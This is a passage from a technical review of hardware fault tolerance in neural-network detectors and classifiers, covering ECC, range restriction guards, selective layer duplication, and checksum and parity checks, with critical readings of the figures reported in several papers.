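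The beam results confirm that such failures persist, although one set of figures is unclear. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* states that ECC lowered the SDC rate by 21% for YOLOv1 and 13.6% for Faster R-CNN. Given the critical shares reported earlier, this would mean that ECC increased critical errors sixfold for YOLOv1 and fourfold for Faster R-CNN. The figures make more sense if the rates fell *to* 21% and 13.6% of their previous values. For every 100 SDCs without ECC, adding ECC would then raise YOLOv1's critical errors from 8 to about 13 and lower Faster R-CNN's from 5 to about 3.

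ECC appears to have removed most silent corruptions without consistently affecting the critical ones. It also increased the rate of crashes and hangs by up to 30%, because the GPU stops the program when it detects a double bit flip. The paper gives all rates relative to a reference configuration to protect business-sensitive information, so they cannot be converted into failures per hour.

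## What protecting selected layers shows

If a layer passes on the errors that ruin detections, stopping them at that layer should prevent most of the failures, so protection experiments can test the conclusions from fault injection. However, they show which path the errors take but not where they start, because protecting one layer also stops errors that reach it from earlier layers.

### How range restriction works

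Most harmful bit flips produce enormous values, which a simple range check can detect. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, introduced a guard of this type called Ranger. It works in three steps:

1. Run the intact network on a sample of training images and record the smallest and largest output of each activation function. Chen and colleagues used about 20% of the training images.
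2. Insert a check with these bounds after each activation function. Pooling and reshaping layers that follow directly cannot enlarge a value, so they get the same bounds.
3. During operation, replace every value outside the bounds.

Suppose the outputs of one ReLU never exceed 10 and those of the next never exceed 1,000. A fault in a pooling layer between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If only the ReLUs have guards, a faulty value of up to 1,000 can continue through the network. A guard on the pooling layer reduces the value to 10.

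The replacement can be the nearest bound or zero. With a lower bound $T_{\mathrm{low}}$ and an upper bound $T_{\mathrm{up}}$, the two options are

$$r_{\mathrm{limit}}(x) = \min\big(\max(x, T_{\mathrm{low}}),\, T_{\mathrm{up}}\big), \qquad r_{\mathrm{zero}}(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } T_{\mathrm{low}} \le x \le T_{\mathrm{up}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared these options on three image classifiers. For weight faults, zeroing reduced the SDC rate by a factor of more than 50, to about 1% or less, while limiting was much less effective. The difference was smaller for activation faults. It is probably larger for weight faults because they can push most of a channel out of range. Limiting then fills the channel with its maximum value, which affects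 the next layer like a strong feature at every position, whereas zeroing removes the channel and leaves the others intact.

Simple comparisons do not detect NaN, because NaN is neither above nor below any bound. A guard needs a separate test for it.

### Guards in DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR

Syed and colleagues found that guards on activation layers alone did not adequately protect transformer detectors. In one example, a flipped bit in an attention layer of DINO-DETR created ghost objects, and these guards removed only some of them. The linear layers in an attention block have no activation function directly after them, so errors in them can spread before reaching a guard. Restricting softmax instead would impair the attention calculation.

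The researchers therefore added protection to the linear layers. Their Global Clipper replaces out-of-range, infinite and NaN values with zero, while Global Ranger limits values to the bounds.

They also tracked the mean and variance of layer outputs in DINO-DETR. When the fault was in a ReLU layer, all the methods kept these statistics within acceptable limits. When it was in a linear attention layer, the Global Clipper still did, but guards on the activation layers did not. This supports the diagnosis that errors escape through the linear layers, although the faults in this demonstration did not necessarily change the detections.

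The table shows the rates of faulty inferences for single flips in the nine highest bits. The unguarded rates for DINO-DETR are from KITTI and BDD100K.

| Detector | Fault in | Without guards | With guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | Activation | 5.7–6.0% | Nearly 0% |
| DINO-DETR | Weight | 7.0–8.6% | Below about 3% |
| Lite-DETR, mixed guards | Activation | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The reduction to 0% claimed in the paper's abstract is roughly correct for activation faults in DINO-DETR, but not for weight faults. If 3% of inferences remained faulty, the guards would have prevented 57% of the failures on KITTI and 65% on BDD100K. The true shares may be higher because 3% is an upper limit.

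The guards also raised DINO-DETR's AP50 on KITTI from 81.6% with weight faults back to its original 86.9%. Some failures remained, but AP50 does not always reflect them, as was the case for Faster R-CNN.

Weight faults may be harder to repair because they affect every token. A guard can remove the extreme values but cannot recover the information they replaced.

Lite-DETR needed a mixed scheme, which Syed and colleagues call the Global Hybrid Clipper. It zeroes out-of-range values in activation layers and limits them in the linear attention layers. Using the same method everywhere worked less well than expected. The researchers attribute this to Lite-DETR's architecture but do not identify the specific cause. One possible cause is that ordinary images sometimes produce values outside the bounds of the linear layers, in which case zeroing would erase correct values. Running the protected detector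 without faults would test this.

### Which attention layers need a guard

To find out which of the four linear layers in an attention block need a guard, Syed and colleagues injected faults into the sampling-offset layer and switched on different combinations of guards. Guarding only the value and output projections, in addition to the activation layers, worked about as well as guarding all four linear layers. For DINO-DETR's 12 blocks, this cuts the additional guards from 48 to 24.

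Every fault in the experiment was in the sampling-offset layer, so the result does not show that the value and output projections are the most vulnerable layers. An error in the offsets can leave the attention calculation only through the output projection, so a guard there can stop it. The value projection comes before the sampling, so its guard can help against such an error only in a later block. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about faults that start in the value projection.

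Zeroing the output projection probably does little harm because a skip connection bypasses the attention calculation. If a NaN offset turns all 256 numbers in a query's attention result into NaN, the guard replaces them with zeros. The query loses that round of attention, but the skip connection still supplies its previous content.

### Errors inside the normal range

A range check cannot detect a wrong value that could also occur in a fault-free run. In the ResNet-50 that Geissler and colleagues tested on ImageNet, the upper bounds ranged from 1 to 45, depending on the layer. In a layer with a bound of 45, an activation could change from 0.5 to 40 undetected.

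In bit-flip experiments on ResNet-50, a single weight fault that left all activations within bounds changed a correct classification in only about 0.005% of cases.

Physical faults often produce zeros or other ordinary values, which can still be critical when they cover most of a channel, as Passarello found in YOLOv3. Flipped kernels and misdirected attention can also leave every value within bounds. Near-perfect results against bit flips therefore do not show that range restriction would work equally well against faults in real hardware.

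Range restriction may also protect box coordinates less well than class labels. Chen and colleagues tested it on six classifiers and two networks that calculate a car's steering angle. The classifiers' average SDC rate fell from 14.92% to 0.44%. One steering network's rate fell from 24.98% to 0.49%, but the other's fell only from 20.42% to 7.35%. The researchers attribute the weaker result to that network's final arctangent function, which can turn a small input error into a large change in angle. Box coordinates, like steering angles, are continuous numbers, so a moderate error can matter even if it would not change a class label.

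In the last classification layer, however, a replacement value can itself create a ghost object. Suppose a background candidate in RetinaNet has a logit of −4.6 (a score of 0.01), the layer's recorded maximum is 5, and a fault raises the logit to 10^19. Limiting the logit to 5 gives a score of 0.993, and setting it to zero gives 0.5, both far above RetinaNet's threshold of 0.05.

Chen and colleagues found that restricting the last layer of their classifiers was ineffective, and they excluded that layer from their injections. They suggest running it twice instead.

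### Real images outside the recorded range

An unusual image can produce correct values outside the recorded bounds. When Chen and colleagues tested the classifier VGG16, this happened for five of 50,000 new images. Limiting the values did not reduce accuracy, but the network misclassified three of the five images when the values were set to zero instead.

A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 50,000 frames in about 28 minutes. If a detector responded like VGG16, zeroing could cause about three wrong results in that time. In the earlier example, hardware faults caused YOLOv3 in unprotected memory to fail about once in 1,000 years of continuous operation. A guard that often alters correct values could therefore do more harm than the faults it prevents.

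Geissler and colleagues saw no fault-free values outside their bounds, but they tested only about 1,000 images per dataset. If five in 50,000 images produced such values, a sample of that size would include none of them about 90% of the time.

Tighter bounds stop more errors but also alter more correct values. For a retrained steering network, Chen and colleagues lowered the bound from the recorded maximum to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults that changed the steering angle by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, but the network's average error without any fault rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. This is a poor trade on hardware that rarely fails, because the loss of accuracy affects all normal operation.

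### Running selected layers twice

Running a layer twice and comparing the results can detect errors of any size. To limit the cost, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ranked the layers of the first YOLO version by

$$R = \frac{\text{number of instructions}}{\text{execution time} \times \mathrm{LVF}}$$

The number of instructions represents the extra computation needed to duplicate the layer, and the execution time represents how many faults the layer is likely to receive. The layer vulnerability factor (LVF) is the share of injected faults that change the output. Layers with the highest $R$ gain the least protection for the extra computation, so they are the first that the method leaves unduplicated.

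For faults in instruction results, allowing 10% of errors to go undetected reduced the overhead to 57%, and allowing 20% reduced it to 45%. The abstract's claim that the method detects more than 90% of errors at under 60% overhead therefore describes a trade-off that was calculated. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues do not report injecting faults into the protected YOLO, so these figures do not independently confirm the layer ranking.

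Selective protection was tested on HOG, an older pedestrian detector that classifies patterns of edge directions. The protection covered HOG's most vulnerable steps but not the one that takes 48% of the running time. The protected versions caught more than 80% of the errors that seriously affected detections. The overhead was 11.8% with error-correcting codes protecting the memory and 84.8% without them. Most of the missed errors came from the unprotected steps and did not affect detections, as expected from the vulnerability measurements.

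Detecting 90% of harmful errors in YOLO adds 57% overhead, which also suggests that either many layers contribute to these errors or the most vulnerable layers have a high overhead to duplicate. If the errors came from just a few layers with low overhead, the total would be much lower.

Duplication does not detect a weight fault if both runs read the same corrupted weight, because their results agree. A permanent circuit fault can also cause the same error in both runs.

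### Checksums for attention and stored weights

A checksum can detect some calculation errors without repeating the whole layer. In Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, the check covers softmax and the multiplication by the values together. In the notation used earlier for attention, it compares the two sides of

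$$\sum_j O_{tj} = \sum_s A_{ts}\Big(\sum_j V_{sj}\Big)$$

The left side adds up the finished output for token $t$. The right side first adds up each value vector, then combines these sums using the attention weights. If a fault changes one number in the output, the two sides no longer match.

Titopoulos and colleagues simulated an accelerator running attention layers from four language models and flipped single bits in its registers. The checker detected 96.9% to 98.9% of the faults. Another 0.6% to 2.7% were false alarms caused by faults in the checker, and 0.3% to 0.5% went undetected, partly because some flips produced NaN. The added circuitry increased chip area by about 5%.

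However, the formula seems to miss errors in queries and scores. Both sides use the same attention weights $A_{ts}$, so such an error changes both equally and leaves no mismatch. The published algorithm also calculates both sides from the same scores. This is hard to reconcile with the high detection rate, because the injections included the registers that hold the queries. If the algorithm works as published, it protects the weighted sum of the values but can miss errors that misdirect attention, which a range check can also miss.

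*FT-Transformer* (2025) uses checksums for the linear operations and tests whether the sums in softmax fall within their theoretical range. It can correct some linear errors from the checksums, and it repeats the calculation when it detects an error in the exponentials.

Faults in stored weights require a different check. Baradaran and colleagues use the lowest bit of each 32-bit weight as a parity bit, set so that the number of ones is even. If an odd number of bits flips, the parity no longer matches and the program sets the weight to zero. This uses no extra memory, whereas Baradaran and colleagues report that the checksum method of Liu and colleagues needs 25% more.

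In experiments on nine image classifiers, parity protection preserved accuracy up to a bit error rate of about 10^-5. Parity cannot detect an even number of flips in the same weight. At that error rate, about four of the 88 million weights in the largest Swin model would have two flipped bits. The experiments left out flips of the top exponent bit, but parity should detect a single flip there too.
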